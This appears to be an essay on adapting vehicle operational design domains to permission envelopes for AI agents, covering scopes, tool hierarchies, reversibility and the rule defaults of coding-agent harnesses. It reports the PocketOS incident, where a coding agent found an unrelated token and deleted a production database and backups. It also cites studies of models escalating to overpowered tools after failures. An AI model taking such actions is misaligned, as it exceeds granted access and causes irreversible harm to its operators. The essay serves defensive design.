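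The best replacement therefore seems to be grouping things by who can change them, with the agent counted among those who can. How quickly a thing changes would then determine how often the harness has to recheck it.

### Published proposals for AI agents

Few researchers have applied ODDs or similar envelopes to software agents, and none of the proposals below measures whether an envelope reduces harm from a deployed agent.

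*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) was an early attempt to set out such categories for AI systems in general. Its five categories are the application, the users and other people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system where a problem arises), protected characteristics such as race and age, and assets. An assessor goes through combinations of these to find hazards, such as a skin cancer classifier that fails on skin tones missing from its training data. Khlaaf concedes that the subcategories overlap, and "data" appears under both vector and assets. The scheme helps people think of risks before deployment, but a harness could not easily use it to stop an action.

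Kang and colleagues' version has four dimensions: asset classes, time windows, data sensitivity, and permitted responses. The permitted domain is a subset of all combinations of these four, as in Shakeri's construction for vehicles. In their worked example, an agent may isolate a test machine from the network without approval. Actions on production accounts need approval from two people, and the agent may never revoke credentials across a whole organisation.

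Kang and colleagues test the framework on two imagined incidents. In one, an agent notices a burst of file renaming on a critical server and takes it for ransomware. It cuts the server off from the network, ends the open sessions and freezes the account that the server's software uses. The renaming was part of an approved data migration. In the audit, the action falls outside the domain because nobody had told the agent about the migration, but logging, human oversight and recovery all pass. Kang and colleagues reasoned their way to these results and took no measurements from a working security team.

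*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an "Agent Operational Envelope" with five parts: permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties that must always hold, regulatory rules, and a level of autonomy ranging from suggesting to full delegation. Its example is an agent that looks for money laundering. The agent may flag a suspicious transaction and file a report, but it may not approve loans or trade, and it must never tell a customer that it has reported them. An agent complies only if every step passes the checks on the first four parts, and the regulatory check applies to the state and the action together.

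Tuan and Sanyal also ran a pilot with 1,800 generated test scenarios. It compared ways of writing tests rather than different envelopes, so it does not show whether the envelope has the right five parts. Scenarios generated from a structured description of an industry covered 48.3% of a list of regulatory requirements, against 33.1% for scenarios built around invented user personas. The structured description's advantage over telling a model only the agent's role and industry was not statistically significant.

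In the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) separate operating conditions from actions. Their ODD has five dimensions: physical, perceptual, contextual, governance, and social or normative. A separate "autonomy envelope" sets the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted tools and actions, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. The ODD determines whether the agent may act, and the autonomy envelope determines how freely. In their illustration, a care robot has to visit three rooms. The system blocks one visit because a clinical procedure has closed the room, but it lets the robot use a badly lit corridor at limited speed because the corridor is still inside the ODD.

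| Proposal | Surroundings | Actions and authority | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf | Application, people, vector, protected characteristics, assets | No separate category | Example hazard entries |
| Kang and colleagues | Assets, time windows, data sensitivity | Permitted responses | Two imagined incidents |
| Tuan and Sanyal | Subject areas | Permitted actions, autonomy level | Pilot of test generation |
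| Bensalem and colleagues | Physical, perceptual, contextual, governance, social | Autonomy level, tools, time before a checkpoint | Argument and an illustration |

None of the four keeps ISO's three groups. The counterpart of weather is the group most often left out. Only Bensalem and colleagues have a similar dimension (sensor availability and visibility), and their example is a robot that can run into poor light. For a software agent, that counterpart is service health, and leaving it out of the operating limits seems like a mistake because a slow payment interface can cause problems.

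Other recent work on agents classifies things by their relation to the agent. The survey *OS Agents* (2025) uses the environment, the observation space (what the agent can find out) and the action space (what it can do). *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) distinguishes the domain that supplies context and knowledge, the domain in which the agent acts, and the domain that verifies and approves its work. A customer's email is easier to place in these schemes because the agent observes it, regardless of who wrote it or how often it changes.

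Guidance for organisations also focuses on authority. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) introduces an "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile", meant to make delegated action auditable and enforceable. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's regulator IMDA, similarly advises bounding risk by defining an agent's limits and permissions.

### Surroundings and actions

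These proposals give so much room to actions because harm in office work depends more on the action taken than it does in driving. An agent handling a customer's email about an order, with all its systems working, might look up the order, which does no harm. It might refund £35 by mistake, which costs £35. Or it might send the customer somebody else's address, which discloses personal data and cannot be undone. The surroundings are identical in all three cases, so the harness could not use a description of them to decide which call to refuse.

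A vehicle's actions are much less varied than a software agent's. It steers, accelerates and brakes, and whether hard braking is dangerous depends mostly on whether the road is icy or a lorry is close behind.

Someone defending the ISO structure could reply that it already covers actions, since the dynamic elements include the vehicle's own speed and manoeuvres. In one ISO example, the maximum speed falls from 70 to 40 km/h in rain. A £100 refund limit belongs in the same category, as the table for the shop shows.

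An agent's surroundings can also turn a permitted action into a mistake. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. It missed two matches because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Every step would have complied with a list of permitted actions, because the agent's job was to screen customers. The relevant condition was a property of the input, much like the language of a road sign.

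This reply is partly right. ISO's structure can hold limits on actions, but it offers little guidance on writing them. An agent with forty tools would need to fit forty sets of actions into a part of the structure meant for one vehicle's speed and a few manoeuvres.

The larger gap is that the ISO taxonomy has no attribute for reversibility. Vehicles can probably do without one, because nobody can undo a collision whichever manoeuvre caused it, and stopping usually limits the damage. Stopping an agent is easy, but it does not recall an email the agent has already sent.

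Kang and colleagues handle this with four control states. In the advisory state, the agent proposes and a person decides. In the reversible state, the agent acts alone, but someone must be able to undo the action within a set time. The high-impact state covers serious actions that someone has authorised beforehand and people must review afterwards. In the halt state, the agent keeps only minimal authority. For the shop, a drafted reply would be advisory, a refund held in a queue for an hour would be reversible, and a completed payment might count as high-impact.

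Reversibility is hard to classify, however. Kang and colleagues cite freezing a service account on a critical workload as an example of a high-impact action, but in their ransomware scenario the agent freezes such an account on a critical server, and they place this action in the reversible state. The rollback passes the audit, although customers had already lost service. "Reversible" can mean that the system returns to its earlier state or that nobody suffers lasting harm, and an envelope needs to specify which.

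On balance, the objection justifies a separate top-level group for actions that records each action's reversibility. The groups that describe the surroundings should stay, as the bank's trial shows. Adding a fourth group would depart from the three that ISO requires, but a shop has no reason to comply with a standard for road vehicles.

### Whether all attributes can stay equally important

ISO's statement that all attributes are equally important can still apply to the test of whether an agent is within its operating limits. Breaching any one limit puts the agent outside them, whether the payment interface is a second too slow or the refund is £800 too large.

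Kang and colleagues keep this equality in a formula for how heavily an incident should count against the organisation that deployed the agent:

L = α·O + β·(1 − P) + γ·M

O is 1 if the action was outside the permitted domain and 0 otherwise. P is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden the agent in time. M is 1 if one of seven conditions of due care, such as tamper-evident logging, had a material failure. The weights α, β and γ are policy choices. Since O takes only two values, acting in the wrong time window adds the same α as acting on the wrong asset.

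The limits can't all be treated equally when somebody has to decide how to respond to a breach. The agent can wait out a slow interface, but a person should review an attempt to refund £900 to a new card. Kang and colleagues set obligations that rise with the consequences of an agent's actions. Advisory agents need only ordinary governance, reversible actions need logging and rehearsed rollback, and high-impact actions also need independent validation and somebody who can cover the losses. Tuan and Sanyal require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy, though they stipulate these requirements rather than derive them. The shop's owner could keep the flat rule for deciding what is inside her envelope and give each limit a severity that determines the response to a breach.

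### What changed in other fields

Engineers have already adapted the ODD for machines other than cars, and their changes are some evidence of which parts depend on roads. The farm researchers kept all three categories and added a process. Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, models cars and drones together, with separate parts for the vehicle's own motion, other moving things, and the environment. He puts the type of area, such as city or motorway, in the environment along with the light. His work is a dissertation proposal, and its main evaluation is not yet done.

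The ODD changed more when it was adapted for ships. Fjortoft and Rodseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, trace how an early version of the ODD for ships became the "operational envelope" during work on an ISO terminology standard. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, define it to include environmental conditions, the ship's functions, the condition of its systems and the division of duties between people and automation. For cars, the last two fall outside the ODD. Lloyd's Register, a classification society that sets technical rules for ships, likewise describes the envelope as an ODD extended with system configurations, changes of state and the allocation of tasks.

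Rødseth and colleagues give practical reasons for including people. A large ship costs so much, and can do so much damage, that paying staff in a remote control centre makes sense. Most merchant ships are also slow and have room to manoeuvre, which gives an operator time to understand a problem. No control system can reliably predict what a person steering another ship will do. The refund agent resembles a ship in two respects, since a refund can usually wait for a person and the agent cannot predict what its correspondents will do. However, its mistakes cost far less than a ship's.

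They also leave out the geographical area. Five of the six approval guidelines they reviewed required it, so moving a ship to new waters could mean a costly new approval. Their envelope instead describes the kind of conditions, and the approval would cover any waters that fit. The shop's table has the same weakness as those guidelines because it names particular systems, so the owner would have to rewrite it if she changed payment company. General descriptions would apply to more systems, but interfaces differ in small ways that matter, such as whether they use pounds or pence, so she would still need to test the new one.

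Regulators have kept the emphasis on people. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* describes a code for autonomous ships under which the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board. According to Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 summary report*, this took effect as a voluntary code on 1 July 2026, and a mandatory version should follow in 2032. MarineLink's *MSC 111 Expected to Adopt MASS Code* lists "operational context" among the draft's chapters.

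There is little evidence from railways. Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025) mention in *VeriODD* that Tonk and Boussif proposed an "operational context" for trains in 2022, which suggests that the road vehicle term did not quite fit railways either.

Each of these adaptations kept the idea of a bounded set of conditions. The three top-level categories carried over best to farming, where a machine still drives over ground among people and animals. The adaptations for farms and the sea, and Rabe's model, all give more attention to what the machine itself does, whether as a process, a motion or a set of duties. This supports giving an agent's actions their own category.

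The maritime version also includes a way to decide when a person must be nearby, which ISO and most of the agent proposals lack. Rødseth and colleagues compare the response deadline, the shortest time for which the automation can keep things safe alone, with the maximum response time, the longest an operator needs to reach the controls and understand the situation. Leaving the ship unattended is safe only while the deadline is longer than the maximum response time. They suggest a maximum response time of roughly 20 minutes for a sleeping crew and one minute for a crew busy with something else. If the refund agent meets a case outside its envelope, the customer can probably wait two days without harm, so an owner who checks her messages every evening can respond soon enough. An agent that defends a network against ransomware may have only minutes, so it would need somebody on duty.

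## What including a whole category permits

The shop owner's envelope lists the payment interface as a system the refund agent may use, but apart from limits on refunds, it doesn't list what the agent may do there. Whether that entry also lets the agent charge a customer's saved card depends on what including a category permits, and the vehicle standards have an explicit rule about this.

Under ISO's rule, anyone who includes a higher-level attribute must ensure that all its predefined sub-attributes are inside the ODD, even those the specification never mentions. ISO gives the example of an ADS that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour. Its manufacturer should state that limit one level down instead of simply declaring "rain". The optional rainfall bands in Khastgir's specification go up to cloudbursts of more than 100 mm an hour, and a plain entry for rain would commit the manufacturer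 to all of them.

Khastgir's earlier wording was vaguer, requiring the author to "comply with all the sub-attributes". ISO's version also adds the word "predefined", which plausibly protects manufacturers from later changes, since a sub-attribute added to the taxonomy after they wrote the ODD would not count as predefined.

ISO's zone rule does the same for places, since including a zone includes everything in it that the author has not explicitly excluded. A manufacturer that includes the hospital grounds also includes the ambulance bay and the car park ramp. The zone rule is riskier than the category rule because the kinds of junction are listed in the taxonomy, while finding the ramp requires a survey of the grounds. ISO also notes that a geofence may already imply attributes from elsewhere in the taxonomy, including weather and traffic.

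Naming a whole category lets authors write short specifications. If a shuttle can't handle roundabouts or intersections, its manufacturer can exclude every kind in Khastgir's taxonomy with the word "junctions". ASAM uses a similar example in the concept paper that preceded OpenODD. The paper also quotes an argument from MUSICC, a catalogue of test scenarios, that authors need expressions such as "rural roads except motorways". Without them, all but the simplest ODDs would have to list every item at the bottom of the category tree.

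A hierarchy also suits readers who need different amounts of detail. A council may only need to know that the shuttle runs on local roads, while a test engineer needs the radius of the tightest bend. ISO lets each author choose the level of detail, as long as the specification names the attributes that inform the tests. New entries have an obvious place, so a manufacturer can add mobility scooters under vulnerable road users without changing the rest of the list.

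### What the links in the tree mean

The inheritance rule works if every child is a type of its parent. If S(x) is the set of situations that fit the description x, then S(light rain) ⊆ S(rain), because light rain is a type of rain. Including the parent therefore includes the child.

ASAM's concept paper objects that in most existing taxonomies the link between parent and child often changes meaning within the tree, and that nobody has formally specified it. Khastgir's taxonomy has this problem. Crossroads are a type of intersection, the edge of a drivable area is a part of that area, and the width of a lane is a measurement. An author who includes "lane specification" presumably does not mean lanes of every possible width.

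The concept paper proposes two separate trees, one for attributes and one for parameters. Attributes are concepts, such as rain, that are either in the ODD or not. Parameters are quantities, such as rainfall rate, with a data type and a unit. Within each tree, every link means "is a type of", so sports car sits under car, which sits under vehicle. Ideally, siblings do not overlap. Parameters describe attributes, so rainfall rate quantifies rain and is no longer its child. The paper left the method of linking the two trees to the later standardisation project.

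This seems the right fix, but it is hard to apply consistently. The concept paper's own sample tree lists "obstruction" as a subclass of connectivity, although an obstruction is not a type of connection.

### Folders, domains, scopes and tools

In many software hierarchies, permission for a parent covers its children. Folders are the closest to ISO's zones, since a program with access to a folder can usually access everything inside it. *MCP-38* (2026) catalogues threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. One of its examples is a file tool that can read and write a user's entire home directory when it needs only one project folder. Home directories often contain saved passwords and keys as well as documents.

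Web domains look similar but are less dependable, because a domain's owner may not write everything published on it. Suppose the shop's owner wants the agent to read the courier's tracking page, so she lets it open the courier's domain and all its subdomains. If the courier runs a customer forum on another subdomain, she has also let the agent read text that anybody can post.

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the user's password. The program receives a token that carries one or more named permissions, called scopes. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) explains how Microsoft names scopes. "User.Read" lets an application read the profile of the signed-in user, and "User.Read.All" lets it read the profile of everyone in the organisation. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server deciding whether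 a token is sufficient must account for hierarchies "where a broader scope implies narrower ones".

Tools also come in groups. If the shop's harness offers the whole payment interface as one group, the entry "may use the payment interface" could include charging a saved card, cancelling a subscription or changing the bank account that receives the shop's takings. The owner had only refunds for cracked kettles in mind, and her £100 limit doesn't apply to these other actions. Under ISO's rule, she would have to accept them all or include only refunds, one level down.

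Even "refunds" is a broad category. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticises OAuth scopes for covering an operator, such as "transfer money", without the particular inputs that a user's task implies. A scope for refunds covers a refund of any size on any order. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes defining least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the authority its job requires, at five levels. The shop could apply them like this:

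| Level | What it limits | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | Refunds, but not charges or bank details |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | No refund when a customer only asks where her parcel is |
| Argument | The inputs to the call | Up to £100, to the card that paid |
| Data | How much the tool returns to the model | The price and delivery date, but not the whole customer record |
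| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that translates emails cannot issue refunds |

Most of this detail does not fit in a tree of systems and tools. The amount of a refund is a parameter in ASAM's sense, and whether a step needs a refund depends on the task. *SkillScope* (2026), which examines packaged instructions and code for agents, makes the more general point that the same action can be legitimate under one task and over-privileged under another.

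### Tools that reach across branches

A more serious problem is that some tools can do the work of many others. Suppose the owner excludes staff mailboxes from the envelope but gives the agent a command shell to organise its case notes. If the password for the mail server is stored on the same machine, the agent can use the shell to read the staff's mail despite the exclusion. A browser signed in to the shop's accounts causes the same problem.

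An agent with a shell can go from a folder of notes to a live database in one command, while a shuttle with permission to use a car park can't use that permission to reach a motorway. The shuttle would have to drive out of the car park and along the roads between, which would give its ADS a chance to detect that it was leaving its ODD.

An incident on 24 April 2026 involved both an over-broad permission and a route around an excluded branch. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a private area for testing code) for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. When it ran into a problem with its credentials, it searched unrelated files, found a token for the company's cloud provider, Railway, and used it to delete the production database and its backups. Computing's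 *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the outage lasted 30 hours.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. Its founder, whose account appears in The Daily WTF's *empty pockets*, wrote that nobody there knew the token had "blanket authority" over Railway's whole programming interface, including the command to delete storage volumes. PocketOS had included the top-level category of permissions while believing it had included only a narrow one beneath it.

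Railway had also built a set of tools specifically for agents and deliberately left out destructive actions, according to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*. This made no difference because the agent called the broader interface directly, where its token still allowed those actions.

General tools are not rare. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers on the public internet, counted 687 tools for running shell commands across 640 servers, all available without authentication. The count suggests that many developers publish shell tools without treating them as special, but because it covers badly protected servers, it doesn't show how many agents in ordinary businesses have a shell.

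Narrow tools can cause a similar problem in combination. *MCP-38* warns that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all the agent's tools. The refund agent's tools for looking up orders and sending replies are each harmless enough alone, but together they can send one customer's address to another.

### Overlapping permissions

It therefore seems better to compare permissions by what they allow than by where they appear in a list. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) does this with the tables in which Google and Microsoft publish what each scope authorises. M(s) is the set of operations that scope s allows, and s is no broader than t when M(s) ⊆ M(t). A grant F may contain several scopes, and its footprint A(F) is the union of their sets. A task T is also a set of operations, and the grant is sufficient for it when T ⊆ A(F). Any operation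 in A(F) but not in T is authority that the task did not need.

In a tree, any group of items has exactly one smallest category that contains them all. Xu found that real scopes often overlap in ways a tree does not allow. For about 30 to 33% of tasks on Microsoft's interface, and 3.2% on Google's, two or more grants were each sufficient, and none contained another. Xu generated the tasks from the companies' own groupings of operations, so real workloads could give different rates.

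For example, a program that needs to read the metadata of a project in Google's BigQuery database can use either of two scopes:

| Scope | Operations allowed | Services reached | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| Read-only access to the cloud platform | 565 | 27 | 61 |

An owner who mainly fears leaks might prefer the first, and one who mainly fears damage might prefer the second, but the hierarchy can't settle which is better. Microsoft rates each permission on a scale from 1 to 4, but this often gives the candidates the same rating. For one task, a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (individual addresses in the interface) and one that reaches 11 are both at level 4.

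### How far permissions exceed the task

Ordinary software often has more authority than its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts that used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub over-privileged. Longo and colleagues collected Microsoft 365 applications, starting with a crawl in September 2025, and found many that asked for access across a whole organisation, such as permission to read and change its directory. Only 1,069 of the more than 8,000 applications had both a public description and a list of permissions, so the rest could be more or less over-privileged.

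None of these figures is about AI agents specifically. They still matter because agents often use the same accounts, tokens and scopes.

Developers may ask for too much access because the supplier offers no narrower permission. *OAuthHub* (2026) analysed 62 applications from Google's marketplace. One of them, Slack's add-on for Google Drive, asks to see, edit, create and delete all of a user's files, although it only needs to create files or change who can see them. The paper suggests that Google's scopes are too coarse, so developers have to fetch more data than they need and filter it afterwards. An author can specify a narrower category only if the supplier has provided one.

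Vehicle manufacturers also have a reason to keep their entries narrow, because a manufacturer that declares "rain" has to test in cloudbursts. Software developers have the opposite incentive, since an agent with a broad scope is less likely to stop halfway for lack of permission. This probably explains much of the excess, and it means ISO's rule would not restrain agents' owners the way it restrains manufacturers.

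Unused authority would matter less if agents kept to the narrowest tool that could do the job. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested this in 544 simulated scenarios in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026). Each scenario offered an agent three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, all sufficient for the task. Six of the eleven models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

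Yang and colleagues also made the narrow tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. The PocketOS agent similarly looked for another token after its own credentials failed.

These models are no longer the newest, and Xu's results for six frontier models look better. When told to take the grant with the least additional authority, the six models chose one that contained no smaller sufficient grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But 18.1% of their choices allowed at least twice as many operations as the narrowest option. The models were also choosing from a short list under an explicit instruction, without tool failures that might have led them to choose broader access. The two studies therefore don't establish that newer models are more careful in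 practice.

Telling models how much a tool allows can help them choose narrower permissions. In a separate experiment where every option was minimal, Xu's models chose the narrowest grant in 54.6% of decisions when they saw only the permissions' names, and in 79.9% when they also saw how many operations each one allowed. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labels showing each tool's privilege reduced needless escalation in every model where it was measurable, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. The privilege labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege.

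### Deriving narrower permissions

Several methods try to determine a narrower set of permissions for each task. MiniScope, which Xu describes, builds a hierarchy from the OAuth scopes of ten applications, computes a minimal set for the agent's plan and asks the user to approve it. *Beyond OAuth* presents PAuth, which derives permissions from the wording of the task, including its inputs. If the task is to refund £35 for a particular kettle, the permission should cover only that refund. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and on a deployment of the agent OpenClaw, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call.

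That is an impressive result, but the shop's tasks arrive in emails from customers, so a dishonest customer can write the text from which the permission is derived. A personal assistant may not have this problem. *Authorization Architectures* warns that task descriptions can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. Each task's permissions would therefore still have to stay within the owner's fixed envelope.

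The Model Context Protocol specification is more gradual. An agent's software starts with a minimal set of scopes and requests more when a server refuses a call. Each new request should include the scopes it already had, so permissions accumulate. Within a single task, this may add few unnecessary permissions. Xu simulated 23,448 short workflows on Google's interfaces, and in about 99% of them, taking the narrowest option at each step led to the smallest grant for the whole workflow. Over months of different tasks, the total could still become large unless somebody removes old scopes.

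Support for this approach was also poor. WunderGraph, a software company, warned in its documentation that as of April 2026 most MCP clients could not request extra scopes after a refusal. One workaround it suggested was to include all the required scopes, which brings back the broad initial grant.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues for computing permissions when someone assigns the work, because an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives. This protects better than asking the model to choose well. However, it works only if the agent cannot reach any other credentials, and PocketOS had left one in a file.

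ISO's inheritance rule is still worth adopting when writing an envelope. Before the shop's owner includes a category, she should list everything in it, and if she would not accept everything on the list, she should include something narrower. She can find what a scope includes in the supplier's tables, where they exist, and what a folder includes by opening it. A shell has no such list, so she should assume it includes everything the machine's credentials and network connection can reach.

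Excluding a branch is much less reliable for agents than for vehicles. To keep the agent out of the staff's mail, the owner has to make sure that none of its tools, in any branch, can use the mail password. Keeping a category "predefined" also takes more work in software, because a payment company can add an operation to an existing scope, and every agent with that scope may then be able to use it. The owner would need to keep a copy of the list of operations she approved and compare it with the current list whenever the interface changes.

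## What happens to anything the specification does not mention

The ODD of the Capri shuttle limits wind, rain and snow but has no entry for fog. Whether the shuttle may run in fog depends on what an omission means. ISO allows an ODD to leave out attributes that are irrelevant to the system, depending on the format used.

ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD describes two ways to treat conditions that the specification does not mention. In restrictive mode, they are outside the ODD, so if the specification does not mention fog, the shuttle does not run in fog. In permissive mode, anything that the taxonomy contains and the specification does not exclude is inside the ODD, so the shuttle can run in fog, perhaps with sensors that nobody has tested in it.

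### Single statements and whole specifications

ASAM applies the words "permissive" and "restrictive" both to single statements and to whole specifications. A statement is permissive if it puts an item inside the ODD ("suitable: motorway") and restrictive if it puts an item outside ("unsuitable: T-junction"). Authors can mix the two kinds, but they have to check for themselves that the statements together give the scope they intended. The mode of the whole specification affects only items that no statement covers.

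A blank ODD specifies only a taxonomy and a mode. The vehicle may then drive in every condition the taxonomy lists if the mode is permissive, and may not drive anywhere if it is restrictive. ASAM therefore requires only the taxonomy and the mode in an ODD. It still recommends stating numerical limits in either mode, because a blank permissive ODD implies that the vehicle can handle every lane width in the taxonomy, and an ordinary car is unlikely to manage a lane 1.5 metres wide.

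Restrictive mode can also produce odd results. One of ASAM's examples selects restrictive mode and lists only motorways as allowed. If the taxonomy has entries for weather, a literal reading excludes all of them, including sunshine. A car is always in some kind of weather, so this ODD would be empty. One of the two draft syntaxes in the concept paper avoids the problem by giving each unmentioned attribute a default value, so that leaving out rain could mean "no rain".

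ASAM warns that lawyers use "permissive" in the opposite way. In law, "the court allows act x" is permissive language, but a specification made up of such sentences is in restrictive mode, because everything it does not allow is outside the operating domain. ASAM's own usage can cause the same confusion, since it also calls a single allowing statement permissive. The usual software terms, "allowlist" and "denylist", are clearer. An allowlist works like restrictive mode, and a denylist works much like permissive mode.

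### The cloudburst example

The concept paper distinguishes three cases:

| The item | Restrictive mode | Permissive mode |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own statement | The statement decides | The statement decides |
| Is in the taxonomy but has no statement | Outside | Inside |
| Is not in the taxonomy | Outside, even if the taxonomy gains it later | Outside, but inside if the taxonomy gains it later |

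The last case causes the most trouble. In ASAM's example, the taxonomy has four kinds of rainfall: low, medium, heavy and thunderstorm. One manufacturer writes a restrictive ODD that allows low and medium rainfall, and another writes a permissive ODD that excludes only thunderstorms. Cloudbursts are outside both ODDs because the taxonomy doesn't list them.

A committee then adds "cloudburst" to the taxonomy. The restrictive ODD still covers only low and medium rainfall. The permissive ODD now includes cloudbursts, although nobody has tested the car in one or edited the specification. The manufacturer could not have excluded cloudbursts from the start, because the taxonomy had no term for them.

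Leaving numerical limits aside, a restrictive ODD contains only the items the author includes, while a permissive ODD contains everything in the taxonomy except the items the author excludes. If the author's lists stay the same, adding an item to the taxonomy therefore enlarges the permissive ODD but not the restrictive one.

A restrictive ODD is safe from such additions only if its entries are specific. An entry for "rainfall" as a whole might include cloudbursts, unless ISO's restriction to "predefined" sub-attributes applies. A permissive ODD could be equally stable if it named a fixed version of the taxonomy. Its author would then have to review each new version before adopting it.

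### The case for each default

ASAM recommends restrictive mode for the whole specification, particularly for narrow ODDs, and quotes the MUSICC project's argument that the real world contains conditions no taxonomy has modelled. A restrictive ODD clearly excludes them, which agrees with the definition in J3016, since engineers are unlikely to have "specifically designed" a system for something they did not foresee. MUSICC considers it unclear whether a permissive ODD includes these conditions. ASAM's table does provide an answer, but that answer changes when the taxonomy changes.

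Permissive mode suits wide domains. A robotaxi might handle almost everything in a city apart from snow and roundabouts, and a permissive ODD needs only two lines to exclude those. A restrictive ODD would need an entry for every road surface, sign and kind of street furniture, or at least for their parent categories. If whoever wrote the ODD forgot one, the vehicle would have to treat an ordinary street as outside its ODD. It might then request that a person take over, or stop, which is itself risky in traffic.

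Computer security settled long ago on refusing access unless a rule grants it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) lists this among its design principles as "fail-safe defaults," on the grounds that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone forgets an entry on an allowlist, the system turns away a legitimate user, who complains, and somebody fixes the list, whereas a forgotten entry on a denylist lets in someone the system should have refused, and this may go unnoticed for years.

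This argument is stronger for an agent's actions than for a vehicle's surroundings. Every tool call passes through the harness, which can refuse any tool that isn't on the list, even one nobody imagined. An ADS cannot control the weather, and if its sensors do not recognise volcanic ash, it cannot detect that it is driving in a condition its ODD does not list. A refusal is also less disruptive for the refund agent than for a vehicle, because most refunds can wait.

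The advantage does not extend to the agent's surroundings. The shop's owner can deny the agent every tool she has not listed, but an email attempting a type of fraud she has never heard of will arrive in the mailbox looking like any other.

### A new tool on a familiar server

The software equivalent of the cloudburst is a new tool on a server that the agent already uses. It widens the agent's permissions much as a new operation in an existing scope does. Suppose the payment company runs a server with three tools, which look up a payment, issue a refund and check a refund's progress. The shop's owner is happy with all three, so she writes one rule that allows every tool on the server. In June the company adds a tool that changes the bank account that receives the shop's takings. Her rule allows the new tool immediately, although nobody at the shop has approved it.

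Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supports such rules. According to its documentation, a single wildcard can allow every tool on a named server, while a narrower one can allow only tools whose names begin with, say, "get". The narrower rule is safer, but it relies on the supplier to choose names that describe what the tools do.

In one respect, the new payment tool is a worse problem than the cloudburst, because it gives the agent a power it did not have the day before. Cloudbursts existed before the committee named them, so the new entry changed only the document. Suppliers can also add tools whenever they like, whereas ISO and BSI revise their documents every few years.

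If the owner had listed the three tools by name, the new one would have matched no rule, and the result would have depended on the default of the product she uses.

### How coding agents apply their rules

Coding agents commonly use three kinds of rules. An allow rule lets a matching tool call run, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule makes the harness ask a person first. A call can match several rules, so the outcome can depend on the order in which the harness checks them.

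Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later one is more specific. If a user denies all commands for a cloud service, an allow rule for one harmless command of that service has no effect. A user can therefore allow everything on a server except one tool, much like MUSICC's "rural roads except motorways", but cannot deny everything except one tool. Instead, the user has to allow that tool and leave the rest to the default.

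OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reaches a similar result by a different method. OpenAI's *Rules*, as it stood in May 2026, describes rules for commands that Codex tries to run outside its sandbox, a closed-off area in which the operating system limits what a program can reach. If more than one rule matches a command, the strictest applies, with "forbidden" above "prompt" and "prompt" above "allow". A rule that does not state a decision defaults to "allow", the most permissive of the three.

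Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, checks the lists for its agents in the order deny, allow, ask. If the shop has an allow rule for refunds and an ask rule for refunds above £50, an £80 refund waits for the owner's approval under Claude Code's order. Under Docker's order, it goes through without her approval because the allow rule matches first. An owner who copied her rules from one product to the other could lose that check without noticing.

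When no rule matches, the result depends on a global setting:

| Product and setting | A call that matches no rule |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual mode | The harness asks a person |
| Claude Code, "don't ask" mode | The harness refuses |
| Claude Code, auto mode | A classifier, which is a second model, usually decides |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | The call runs |
| Codex, standard settings | The command runs inside the sandbox, and Codex asks before going beyond it |
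| Codex, network filter on | The filter blocks any web domain that the user has not allowed |

The "don't ask" mode is close to ASAM's restrictive mode, and the bypass mode is close to the permissive one, but neither matches exactly. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build their own agents, "don't ask" mode still runs calls that never need approval, such as reading files in the working directory. Bypass mode still applies deny rules and stops for a few especially dangerous actions.

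The same documentation warns that an allowlist has no effect in bypass mode, because Claude Code applies the mode before it checks the allow rules. The list only specifies which calls can skip a prompt. A developer who lists just the file-reading tool and then turns on bypass mode has therefore also approved writing files and running shell commands.

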